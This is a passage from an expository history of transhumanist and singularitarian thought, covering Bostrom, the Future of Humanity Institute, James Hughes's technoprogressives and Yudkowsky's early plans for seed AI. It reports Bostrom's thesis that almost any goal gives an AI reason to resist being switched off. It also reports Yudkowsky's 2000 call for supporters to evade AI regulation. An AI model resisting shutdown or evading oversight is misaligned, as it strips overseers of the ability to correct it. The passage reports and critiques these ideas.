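Bostrom proposed instead to influence the order in which technologies arrive, an approach he called differential technological development. Governments and researchers would slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

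Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology. A destructive machine that copies itself may be easier to build than a defence that can find and stop it. Suppose somebody will be able to build the machine in 10 years, the defence will take 16, and each year in between has a 2% chance of catastrophe. The risk over those six years is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If governments slow all research so that both technologies arrive five years later, the gap is still six years and the risk is unchanged. If they move engineers to the defence and finish it three years sooner, the risk falls to about 6%.

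The example assumes that people can tell protective research from dangerous research. Bostrom acknowledged that many components of destructive nanomachines would also have harmless uses. Biology has the same difficulty. In 2002 researchers in New York built the polio virus from its published genetic sequence and paralysed mice with it, using skills that are also valuable in medicine.

Superintelligence is an even harder case because it appears on both of Bostrom's lists. He ranked it among the gravest risks, yet wrote that it "seems especially worth promoting". He preferred it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because a superintelligence could help design defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not help make a superintelligence safe. This argument holds only if the builders already know how to make the superintelligence friendly. He also reported a common guess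 among specialists that somebody would build the first molecular assembler around 2018, give or take a decade. Nobody has built one, while AI has advanced quickly, so fear of nanotechnology is now a poor reason to hurry the development of superintelligence.

Bostrom had another reason for haste. About 150,000 people die each day, and he calculated that a week's delay to life extension would mean a million avoidable deaths. That figure is too high, since it includes deaths from every cause. But his rule of thumb was to minimise existential risk, which can conflict with haste. With about 6.3 billion people alive in 2003, one percentage point of extinction risk was equivalent to 63 million expected deaths, or some 60 weeks of delay by his figures. A five-year pause would have had to reduce the risk by more than four percentage points to be worth it for the people then alive. Longtermists, who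 give great weight to future generations, would accept the pause for a much smaller reduction in risk.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* how Bostrom came to work on these questions full-time. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of the money paid for Bostrom's new institute within the Faculty of Philosophy. He hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians.

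At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. The institute joined a European project on improving cognition, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a plan for scanning and emulating a whole brain. Their second interest was catastrophe, and Bostrom co-edited a collection of essays on it in 2008. In the early 2010s the institute largely wound down its research on enhancement. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book.

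In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have a worthless goal, and that almost any goal gives it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. His best-known example, which he had published in 2003, is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The book was a bestseller. Elon Musk praised it and donated to the institute, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk.

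According to Ough, the institute's researchers were also among the first to run experiments on alignment, when most work on it was theoretical. After a period there, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers are used to train it. Owain Evans and two junior researchers made a widely used test of whether models answer truthfully.

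Relations with Oxford were getting worse. The philosophers in the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while Bostrom's staff wanted ideas that could improve the world. His researchers had no teaching duties, and many were not philosophers. They invented a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant. In late 2020 the university froze the institute's hiring and fundraising.

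Staff blamed Oxford's bureaucracy, but some also blamed Bostrom. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 and, in his letter, accused Bostrom of putting his own research before relations with the university. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 with a statement about "increasing administrative headwinds". Ough's account of the quarrel depends heavily on former staff, because Oxford gave him only a general statement and the faculty's chair declined an interview. The scandal over Bostrom's 1996 email came more than two years after the hiring freeze, so it cannot have started the conflict.

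### From boundless expansion to existential threat?

In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman. The libertarian vision is of revolutionary change, and the liberal one is of gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement. The third is conservative in the sense that its supporters want to protect intelligence and civilisation from existential risk. The three visions correspond fairly well to the Extropians, the early World Transhumanist Association and the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's history is good evidence for a shift, since its researchers gave up most of their work on enhancement as they took up AI risk.

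Transhumanists were already concerned about the dangers of new technology before 2000. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology and make its introduction safe. In 1993, Vinge predicted that the human era would end. In the 1998 Principles, More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". Bostrom's park-bench superintelligence, from the same year, was an early version of his paperclip machine.

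Transhumanists came to give the danger more weight. Max More gave caution half a sentence in a section that urges Extropians to surge ahead. By 2009 the Declaration placed reducing existential risk among the causes that most deserved money, and researchers at Oxford were being paid to study it. Hopes of expansion survived the shift. Bostrom wanted to prevent catastrophe partly because it would deprive people of a posthuman future, so Taillandier's title describes a change of emphasis more than a change of goal.

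### Humanity+

Bostrom went on to study catastrophe full-time, but the association did not. It had renamed itself Humanity+ by March 2009, when its board adopted the revised Declaration. Members also fought over control of the board that year. As of 2026, Humanity+ is a non-profit educational organisation that promotes the ethical use of technology to improve the human condition. Its website offers the Declaration, the FAQ and *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, in which the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More (1983, last revised 2020) calls ageing a disease. Vita-More was president of the Extropy Institute shortly before it closed and is now the executive director of Humanity+.

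## The technoprogressives

James Hughes, a sociologist who helped to reorganise the World Transhumanist Association in 2001, wanted transhumanists to take up redistribution themselves rather than leave it to ordinary politics. He was a social democrat who thought that human enhancement would go badly without a strong welfare state. For years he argued this to libertarian transhumanists while telling the left to stop fearing technology. He first called his position "democratic transhumanism", but by 2009 he and his allies preferred "technoprogressive".

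### Enhancement, equality and the body

In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) starts from the claim that people are generally happier when they take rational control of the forces that govern their lives. Science gives them control over nature, and democracy over society. (The text is dated December 2002 but describes a 2003 conference, so Hughes must have added to it later.) He borrows from the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that real freedom requires health care, education and limits on inequality, and he adds enhancement to this list. If rich parents can buy their children better health, longer lives and sharper minds, a society that already provides schools and hospitals for everyone has the same reason to provide these enhancements. He wants national health insurance to pay for them.

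Hughes also defended enhancement as a matter of "morphological freedom", the ability to change one's own body, including its abilities, weight, sex and racial features. He thought people already claim this right when they use contraception, change sex or take drugs, so he looked for allies in the movements for reproductive rights, transgender rights and drug law reform. At the 2003 conference, the activist Vanessa Foster told a largely straight and male audience that transsexuals were the first transhumanists. Hughes also cited Randy Wicker, a gay rights campaigner since the 1960s, who defended cloning because it would end heterosexuals' monopoly on reproduction.

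Hughes wanted to give rights to all intelligent persons, human or not, including enhanced people and thinking machines. He also supported the campaign to extend human-level protections to great apes.

Hughes made the case at length in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) summarises the book's thesis that social-democratic transhumanism is the natural product of the egalitarian wing of the Enlightenment and could unite political causes that have little contact with one another.

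### A third axis in politics

Hughes described twentieth-century politics with an economic axis, covering taxes, trade unions and the welfare state, and a cultural axis, covering religion, nationalism and civil liberties. A person's place on one axis is a poor guide to their place on the other. He thought biotechnology was adding a third axis, "biopolitics", with transhumanists at one end and "bio-Luddites", who reject biotechnologies as violations of the natural order, at the other. Combining this third axis with the division between left and right gives four camps.

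| | Welcomes human enhancement | Wants to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Hughes and the democratic transhumanists, who want public money to pay for safe enhancements | Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who built coalitions against gene patents, cloning and surrogate motherhood |
| Right | Libertarian transhumanists, who want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves in a free market | Leon Kass, chairman of President George W. Bush's bioethics council, who opposed cloning and, by Hughes's account, even in vitro fertilisation |

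The table simplifies his scheme. Kass counts as right-wing mainly because of his cultural views, and three axes really produce eight corners.

Hughes's best evidence for the new axis was a petition that Rifkin circulated in 2002. More than a hundred prominent bioethicists and progressive activists signed it, implicitly endorsing a Republican bill to criminalise medical research using embryos. Left and right had apparently joined forces against biotechnology, but Hughes also reported that many of the signers did not know what they had endorsed. This suggests that the alliance was shallower than his argument required.

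Hughes compared the biopolitics of his day with socialism in 1864, when Marx helped to found the International Workingmen's Association and mass parties were still to come. This forecast did not come true. In a 2016 IEET letter to supporters, he wrote that after the 2008 economic crisis people cared less about enhancement and more about economics, race, religion and national security, and that the world reminded him of 1932. The biopolitical axis can still help to sort opinions on cloning or embryo research, but voters have not realigned along it.

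### The case to the left and the case to libertarians

Most nineteenth-century socialists admired machines. Hughes attributed the left's later distrust of technology to Nazi eugenics, the atomic bomb, the environmental movement and the counterculture. He replied that technologies do not determine who has power and only give people new things to fight over. He added that a left that rejected biotechnology as a product of capitalism would have to reject every other modern technology too. He also expected particular technologies to remove old causes of inequality. Artificial wombs would free women from the burdens of pregnancy, and universal access to genetic choice would let all parents give their children the same capacities as other children. Finally, he argued that a movement cannot attract supporters with pessimism.

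These claims are in tension. If technologies do not determine who has power, an artificial womb will not free women by itself, and an employer could use it as an excuse to abolish maternity leave. The benefits Hughes promised depend on the left first winning the political argument about how to use the technology.

When arguing against libertarians, Hughes admitted that he could not prove social democracy better than a perfectly free market, since nobody has ever observed one. So he looked for reasons that a transhumanist would already accept, starting with the risk of catastrophe. A libertarian might require a nanotechnology firm to insure itself against the damage it could do, but Hughes argued that no insurance could cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere, and that only governments could take the necessary precautions. He wrote that even Max More had moved away from libertarianism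 after thinking about such cases.

He also appealed to self-interest. Frightened voters will ban unregulated technologies, he argued, so a libertarian who fights every safety rule helps the bio-Luddites. Voters will not accept technologies that make rich children cleverer than poor ones unless the poor can have them too. Workers who lose their jobs to machines may start smashing the machines unless the state shortens the working week and guarantees an income. Overly generous patents slow research. Enhanced people will at first be a small minority, and a hostile majority would heavily outnumber them even if they had guns and superior reflexes, so they would be safer under a strong democratic state that protects minorities.

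Finally, Hughes accused libertarian transhumanists of inconsistency, because they follow Hayek in trusting what evolves without a planner, yet want to replace the evolved human body with a planned one. A follower of Hayek has a good answer, since Hayek objected to planning for other people, and someone who redesigns her own body is planning only for herself. The accusation applies better to parents who choose their children's genes. Hughes's stronger point was that markets are no more natural than democracies, since every working market needs laws, courts and police.

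### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) as a left-of-centre think tank to work alongside the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). Hughes dates the founding to 2005, while other sources give 2004. He recruited transhumanists who agreed that governments should exist, be democratic and provide public goods, so the institute avoided the worst of the movement's quarrels. He kept "transhumanism" out of the institute's name so that other intellectuals could take part without the stigma attached to the term. *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006) reports that Hughes resigned as the association's executive director that year, chiefly to spend more time on the institute.

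The institute had five programmes. It promoted the "Longevity Dividend", the idea that slowing ageing would benefit society as a whole, and it campaigned for the rights of non-human persons. It criticised the hostility to technology in films and novels and studied catastrophic risks. The fifth programme, Cyborg Buddha, examined how neurotechnology might affect moral behaviour and spiritual life. Hughes later conceded that this agenda was suited to an organisation with millions of dollars, while his had a few tens of thousands a year. The institute mattered more as a platform for writers. It promoted Phil Torres, now Émile Torres, who became one of transhumanism's best-known critics.

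### The struggle over the association's board

Hughes's 2012 account describes the events of 2009 as a takeover. He writes that libertarians and singularitarians campaigned to win control of the association's board and pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and a leader of the movement for independent cities at sea. With money from the investor Peter Thiel, he says, they then came to dominate organised transhumanism.

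The libertarians' grievance predated the election. In IEET's *Stefano Vaj and the Complicated Politics of Italian Transhumanism* (2009), Hughes recalls that they had accused him, when he was executive director, of trying to make the association socialist. Simon Young briefly tried to start an explicitly libertarian rival, the World Transhumanist Society. Hughes denied the accusation, saying that he had always wanted a broad association and that it had excluded only advocates of racialism, totalitarianism and authoritarianism.

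An account by the libertarian candidates themselves is hard to find, but the longevity blog Fight Aging! expressed a similar discontent while members were voting in January 2009. *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) complained that the renamed association gave too much attention to "policy, government, control" and too little to progress, and preferred "suitably outrageous extremes, freedom, and getting things done directly". *Humanity+ Board Elections Open*, an undated later post on the blog, said the organisation was doing better than under its old name and that its very different board was perhaps more energetic.

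Members also disagreed about how respectable the movement should become, and not along left-right lines. IEET's *Cosmic Engineers Defend Transhumanism's Radicalism* (2009) reprints a statement from that same month by people who objected to playing down the movement's more futuristic aims. One of them, Giulio Prisco, sat on IEET's board. The philosopher Russell Blackford, writing on the IEET website, interpreted the statement as a response to the debate over the association's branding and mission.

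Records from the time only partly fit the takeover story. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) names eight directors whose terms began that January. Friedman was one of them, but four of the others belonged to the institute's circle. The real break came a year later, when an IEET notice (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, George Dvorsky and Mike Treder were "stepping down". The notice did not suggest that they had been forced out. One reader called it a formal "divorce". The notice added that two of the institute's people would stay on the board and that one of them, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, would chair it.

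Six seats were open in the next election. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2010 Humanity+ Board Elections* (2009) explains that any dues-paying member could stand and vote, so an organised group could have won seats just by getting its supporters to vote. The association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) lists ten candidates, including Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, and Natasha Vita-More, the former president of the Extropy Institute. But Vita-More was also a fellow of Hughes's institute, and another candidate was its intern.

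In April 2010 the new board ended its formal ties with all seven affiliated groups. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+*, lists Hughes's institute and the Singularity Institute among them. A board captured by singularitarians would probably not have cut ties with the Singularity Institute. Cannon, whose own group was the Mormon affiliate, suspected that the directors mainly wanted to drop it without looking anti-religious. He also wrote that Bostrom and Hughes "chose not to continue".

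Hughes was right that the left lost its influence over the association. The 2010 notice does not support his claim that his opponents drove the left out, but it does not refute the claim either, since such notices are usually polite.

### Carrico's objection

The American rhetorician Dale Carrico agreed with most of Hughes's policies. In *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005), an essay on his blog Amor Mundi, he hoped that technological development could end poverty and needless suffering, but only if legitimate democratic processes governed it. He and Hughes defended a basic income on the same conference panel that year. But Carrico thought a democrat should not belong to the transhumanist movement. In *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), on the same blog, he attacked an essay in which Hughes had defended the movement as an heir of the Enlightenment.

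Carrico first disputed Hughes's facts. Hughes had presented support for a basic income as part of transhumanism and the Singularity as the obsession of a subculture. Carrico thought that hardly any transhumanists cared about a basic income and that an overwhelming majority believed in some version of the Singularity.

Carrico's main argument was that there is no single thing called "technology" for people of different politics to support together. Hughes had praised a movement in which liberals, conservatives, anarchists, greens and technocrats all contribute to one vision. According to Carrico, people's politics shape what they choose to build, who pays for it and who may use it. A genetic test offered by a public clinic, for example, is different from the same test used by an insurer to decide which customers to refuse. Anyone who campaigns for "technology" and treats these choices as secondary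 leaves them to whoever already has power. Carrico concluded that Hughes, a sincere democrat, was helping authoritarian politics without wanting to.

He also accused bioconservatives and transhumanists, the two ends of Hughes's new axis, of eugenics. In his view, bioconservatives want to preserve an idealised natural human being, transhumanists want to build an idealised superior one, and neither group respects the varied people who exist. He was thinking especially of disabled people who value the lives they have. Carrico wanted research into safe medicine that people could accept or refuse with full information, and he thought they could ask for that without joining a movement.

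Hughes could answer the factual criticisms with survey data. In his surveys of the association from 2003 to 2007, left-wing members outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by about two to one, and he reported that only a minority of transhumanists expected a Singularity by 2050. Carrico gave no figures. But left-wing members do not necessarily support a basic income, and the surveys covered only one organisation. On eugenics, Hughes replied to critics in general that almost all transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom and want genetic therapies to be available to everyone. This reply addresses coercion, but not Carrico's worry about who decides which bodies count as improved.

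Hughes defended the broad coalition in the IEET article on Italy, arguing that politics has many dimensions, so one can change allies from issue to issue. He was happy to fight bioconservatives beside the libertarian journalist Ron Bailey and then fight Bailey over universal health care. By 2016 he had moved closer to Carrico's view. He told the IEET's supporters that transhumanism was "far too limited to build a political project around" unless it drew on existing political thought, and that attempts to get beyond left and right always end up somewhere on the political map. Thiel's support for Donald Trump had helped convince him.

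### How technoprogressives differ from singularitarians

Hughes had distrusted the Singularity for a decade before he wrote his fullest comparison. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) called it a deus ex machina, the god ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot. He thought it appealed to libertarians because it would arrive without collective action. His colleague Mike Treder (2009), in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, wrote that the institute's job was to promote principles for guiding technology, since nobody can know which spectacular inventions will arrive or when.

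In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) used a survey of the institute's readers as an occasion to set out the differences. He agreed with the singularitarians that rapid advances in AI, brain science and uploading were plausible, and that governments should start preparing for their risks and benefits. But some singularitarians held that only a friendly, godlike AI could protect humanity from a hostile one. Hughes, who elsewhere called this hope messianic, wanted public policy to provide the protection. He argued that governments were already learning skills they would need to control dangerous software, which does not have to be intelligent to do harm, in existing struggles over cyber-warfare, cyber-crime and the regulation of technological risk.

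This plan would take too long to work in a hard takeoff. Hughes thought people overestimated the likelihood of one because they held a quasi-religious belief in a sudden end of the old world. Even if this explains why some people believe in a hard takeoff, it is not evidence against one. He expected social effects to accumulate gradually, which would make them easier to control democratically, but he did not discuss whether each improvement in AI would set off further ones.

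Hughes was more persuasive about money. Some singularitarians expected self-replicating machines to provide everything for everybody after most jobs had disappeared. Hughes asked who would make the owners share. In a country with ten million adults and a national income of $500 billion, a basic income of $15,000 per adult would cost $150 billion, or 30% of national income. If automation doubled the national income, the same payment would take only 15%, but the government would still have to tax the machines' owners, who may have gained political influence along with their wealth. Hughes therefore wanted technoprogressives to join the current debates on austerity and welfare instead of waiting.

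Hughes also raised two difficult questions for his own position, which he left unanswered. If AI can be as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, someone may have to stop a country from building it, so he asked whether technoprogressives would support transnational police actions of the kind that had led to the invasion of Iraq and to tensions with Iran. He also asked about building off switches into the internet, which could contain a dangerous AI but also help governments such as China's silence their citizens.

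The worry had come up before, in 2009, when a commenter on Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi, accused Hughes of itching to create the "Turing Police", the force that controls AI in William Gibson's fiction, and called this a budding left-wing authoritarianism. Carrico replied that regulation by legitimate and accountable authorities is not authoritarian. That argument works within a democracy, where voters can dismiss the government that sent the inspectors, but not for a raid on a foreign data centre, whose owners have no vote over the people who ordered it. Hughes's world federalism suggests a possible answer. He wanted a standing United Nations army, and an elected world government could hold such a force to account. But no such government exists, and AI may well become dangerous before one does.

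### The Technoprogressive Declaration

After losing the association, technoprogressives began to organise under their own name. Their most active national group was Technoprog, the French Transhumanist Association. According to The Kurzweil Library's *TransVision 2014* (2014), French critics often equated American transhumanism with "ultra-liberal" politics, which in France means extreme support for free markets. This gave Technoprog's members a reason to keep their distance from the Californians. In November 2014, Technoprog hosted an international conference in Paris on how human enhancement could serve social justice.

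A caucus there wrote the Technoprogressive Declaration. Hughes (2014), in *Technoprogressive Declaration*, names the drafters as himself, the members of Technoprog, David Wood of the London Futurists and Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism. They declared the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and said that emerging technologies could make it dramatically better or worse. They asked for:

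- far more government research into anti-ageing therapies, and universal access to the results
- an end to the distinction between therapy and enhancement
- reforms to speed up the approval of drugs and medical devices
- a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong access to education for every human being
- rights for all persons, human or not
- transnational cooperation against existential risks

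The drafters also promised solidarity with organisations of workers and the unemployed, and with movements for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual and gender minorities, and digital rights. This is Hughes's list of allies from a decade earlier, with organised labour and internet activists added.

An Extropian of 1995 would have rejected most of the demands. Faster drug approval is the exception, and it is in some tension with the drafters' call for well-regulated technology. They did not explain how to speed up approval without lowering the standard of proof, or which taxes would pay for the guaranteed income.

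The drafters did not all see the text the same way either. In IEET's *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, Twyman presented it as an attempt to go beyond left and right where possible, an ambition Hughes dismissed two years later. By Hughes's count, dozens of futurist groups and hundreds of individuals still endorsed the text. According to a press release on Wood's blog, dw2blog, transhumanists from 20 countries united around a technoprogressive statement at a conference in Brussels in 2017.

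### Technoprogressive policy on AI

The Declaration mentions artificial intelligence only once, as a cause of job losses. Hughes cared about AI's other dangers, but by 2016 he thought that better-funded organisations had taken over the work on them. He credited Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute with putting AI risk on the international agenda and told supporters that his own institute should move on from catastrophic risks. He still quarrelled with the people who studied those risks, and called some of their work "apocalyptic and anti-political". He now planned to build a worldwide technoprogressive movement, starting with a book of policy briefings like those of the large Washington think tanks.

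Work and income remained his main themes. He was still discussing his 2002 proposals when Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda Etxebarria interviewed him as a "democratic transhumanist" for *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income* (2024). In France, Technoprog has tried to present its views to public bodies. Its president, the historian Marc Roux, has spoken at the National Assembly and appeared before the national ethics committee, according to IRCAM's speaker biography, *Marc Roux*.

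In 2026 a government might have to decide whether to license the most capable AI systems, limit the computing power that companies use to train them, or stop their development for a time. The Declaration offers principles for that decision, which are to regulate the technology well, share its benefits with everyone and cooperate across borders. It does not choose among licensing, computing limits and a pause. It also does not answer the questions Hughes had asked sixteen months earlier about who would enforce such rules abroad and how to prevent a censor from controlling an off switch.

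## The singularitarians

The first organised singularitarians, who came together in 1999, hoped that governments would not interfere until somebody had built a superintelligence, whereas James Hughes wanted elected governments to protect people from dangerous AI.

The word "singularitarian" is older than the group. In *Re: Transhumanist Definitions*, a glossary he posted to the Extropians' list in December 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky credits it to Mark Plus, who used it in 1991 for anyone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Plus did little with it. Yudkowsky later said, in a remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. From then on, Yudkowsky used it for someone who acts to bring about a Singularity.

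The movement began as a mailing list. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, told the Extropians that their list had too little practical discussion, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. He would approve every member of the new list himself. Its charter ruled out philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle, which he referred back to the Extropians. He thought the movement had plenty of intelligent people but not much money, so he promised to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" who showed an interest.

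### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, set out nine principles, which he revised in April 2001. Four of them define a singularitarian.

He let the term "Singularity" cover almost any expectation. One member might predict economic growth fast enough to end poverty, and another a planet rebuilt as computers, with every human uploaded into a private paradise. He thought both should do much the same work in the meantime.

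Yudkowsky's definition of a singularitarian differs from Mark Plus's because it includes a principle of activism, which requires more than believing that a Singularity will come. He rated someone who helps when a chance arises as meeting this principle by 25%, someone who looks for chances by 50%, and someone who plans and creates them by 80%.

In "The Singularitarian Principles", Eliezer Yudkowsky used "ultratechnology" to mean that the Singularity is a natural rather than supernatural event, which people cause with machines. He distinguished technology, which works by pressing a button, from magic, which works by chanting a spell. Singularitarians could have religious motives as long as these did not affect the engineering, but he wrote that anyone who wanted to bring about the biblical Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist rather than a Singularitarian.

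The principle of globalism requires a singularitarian to share the fate of the rest of humanity. A woman who wants to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind is trying to cause a Singularity, but she is not a singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. The principle requires only equal treatment, so a singularitarian could believe that superintelligence would exterminate humanity, provided he accepted that it would exterminate him too.

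The other five principles describe what most singularitarians believed, and a member could reject any of them.

| Principle | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Apotheosis | The Singularity may offer every person endless life and endless growth of mind |
| Solidarity | Humanity's best chance of survival is to create the Singularity as fast as possible |
| Intelligence | Past thinkers went wrong because they lacked arguments that came later, so greater intelligence is the best hope of learning what is right |
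| Independence | Members share a goal but have no leaders; a donor who pays for another member's project is pursuing her own aim and is owed no gratitude |
| Nonsuppression | Members do not try to ban or delay one another's technologies |

Yudkowsky made his case for hurrying under the heading "Solidarity". He argued that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can only choose which comes first. He thought a superintelligence, unlike a weapon, might have a conscience. He also argued that delay would leave people then alive to die of old age, and he wanted his four grandparents to live to see the Singularity. He even said that a superintelligence certain to kill everybody might still be a goal for all of humanity, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

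Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology as a weapon and expected it to lead to a very short war across the whole planet, but he opposed any ban on developing it. He thought a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. It would also start a quarrel among futurists, some of whom thought nanotechnology essential and AI deadly, and each side would waste its strength sabotaging the other. Finally, a politician who had learned to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI. Nick Bostrom wanted governments to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Yudkowsky agreed only with speeding up the protective ones, although he did support stopping the spread of weapons that already existed.

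### The Plan to Singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out a programme of work for the race against nanotechnology. The aim was to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, based on his guess at how soon somebody had to finish the AI to be ahead of a nanotechnological war.

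He thought a mind was too complex for any single project to write, so the plan spread the labour in four steps:

1. Volunteers would build an open-source framework for AI programs, called Aicore, and a new programming language, Flare.
2. Businesses would adopt early versions to find bugs and to cut the cost of writing software.
3. Their money and improvements would create an AI industry, and programs that understood source code would become steadily better at improving it, including their own.
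4. A non-profit Singularity Institute would pay a team to write the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

His main evidence that this could work was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in games and chip design. Flare existed only as half a megabyte of notes, and he admitted he was advertising software nobody had written.

The safest path in the plan required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, sympathetic programmers, company directors who did not object and "no interference from politicians". Yudkowsky doubted that politicians would stay out for long, because he thought the idea was too striking to stay secret. He wanted supporters to fight attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. He also wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries, be ready to move the project to Australia or even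 China, and prepare to continue anonymously with encryption if a government banned it.

When the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete. He now believed that a small private team could build the seed AI without an industry or volunteers. Nobody had built one by 2010, and the war he was racing against did not happen either. He was closer to right in expecting AI to earn money by helping programmers. But he had expected people to design the architecture of a mind piece by piece, and the systems that now help programmers are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text.

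His colleagues were just as hopeful about dates. Gordon Worley reported in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* that all their forecasts fell before about 2030, and that the earliest put a hard takeoff between 2005 and 2010. Most agreed that if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it. Worley thought the chance of a bad outcome was high but would fall within a few years as people learned to build Friendly AI. He was not much worried by what he called dumb AI, such as a machine that is told to love its maker and fills the universe with copies of him, because he thought any serious project would easily avoid it. He thought the real danger was an evil AI that wanted everything for itself.

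### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky could recommend haste because he believed that a superintelligence would be good by nature. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of confessions he published in 2008, describes his argument for this in 1997. If some things really are good, a superintelligence, being cleverer than any philosopher, would probably find out what they are. If nothing is really good, a world in which the AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one. Building the AI would therefore either do good or do no harm.

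Both halves of the argument fail. A machine could discover what is right and still not act on it, just as a thief may steal knowing that it is wrong. People who doubt that goodness exists outside human minds still do not want to die.

The case for racing to build AI before nanotechnology depended on Yudkowsky's belief that superintelligence would be naturally ethical. Suppose nanotechnology has a 40% chance of destroying humanity if it arrives before AI, and no chance if AI arrives first. Hurrying is right only if the hurried AI has less than a 40% chance of destroying humanity. While Yudkowsky held this belief, he could put that figure close to zero. If an AI is dangerous unless its makers have first solved a hard problem, the figure is far higher, and racing gives them less time to solve it.

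Yudkowsky slowly gave up the belief that a superintelligence would be highly ethical. In the April 2001 revision of the Principles, he still called it "probably true" but wrote that Friendly AI had made matters more complicated. Two months later, he discussed Friendly AI at near book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because it would eventually fail, and he advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

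Yudkowsky argued that programmers should give an AI the purpose behind their opinions rather than the opinions themselves. He imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both want fewer accidents. An AI with that shared aim can find out which side is safer without its programmers having to settle the dispute first. Ideally, it would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well means.

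Yudkowsky was still fairly relaxed about machines that follow instructions too literally. A sceptic might describe an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing everybody. Yudkowsky replied that everyone in the audience can see this is unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood how people make such judgments might need no special restrictions. He still did not support regulation, and in his table of contents he put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside "selective support".

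Yudkowsky fully reversed his position when he stopped thinking of intelligence as a kind of mind. His *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) traces this change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes to occur. Human intelligence, natural selection and his imaginary effect all narrowed the future to a small part of what was possible. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". Such a process needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery steers towards a different future, and nothing in it favours kindness. He now saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with computers that had no programs to run.

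A reader signing as Roko objected that Yudkowsky had generalised too far. He said that many minds, including human ones, do not consistently maximise anything, and that he had seen no evidence that a self-improving mind would come to do so. If Roko was right, a superintelligence need not resemble the machine Yudkowsky described. The 1997 argument would still fail, because a mind that maximises nothing in particular has no built-in reason to be kind either.

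Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he concluded that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". He was writing six years later and warns that he is unsure of the order of events. One reader placed the change about a year earlier. But the texts of 2000 and 2001 confirm where he started and that his views changed in stages.

### Kurzweil's version

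Many people first came across the word "singularitarian" in the work of inventor Ray Kurzweil. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that a chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". For Kurzweil, a singularitarian is someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This is much closer to Mark Plus's meaning than to Yudkowsky's, because it doesn't require any action. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps jokingly, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

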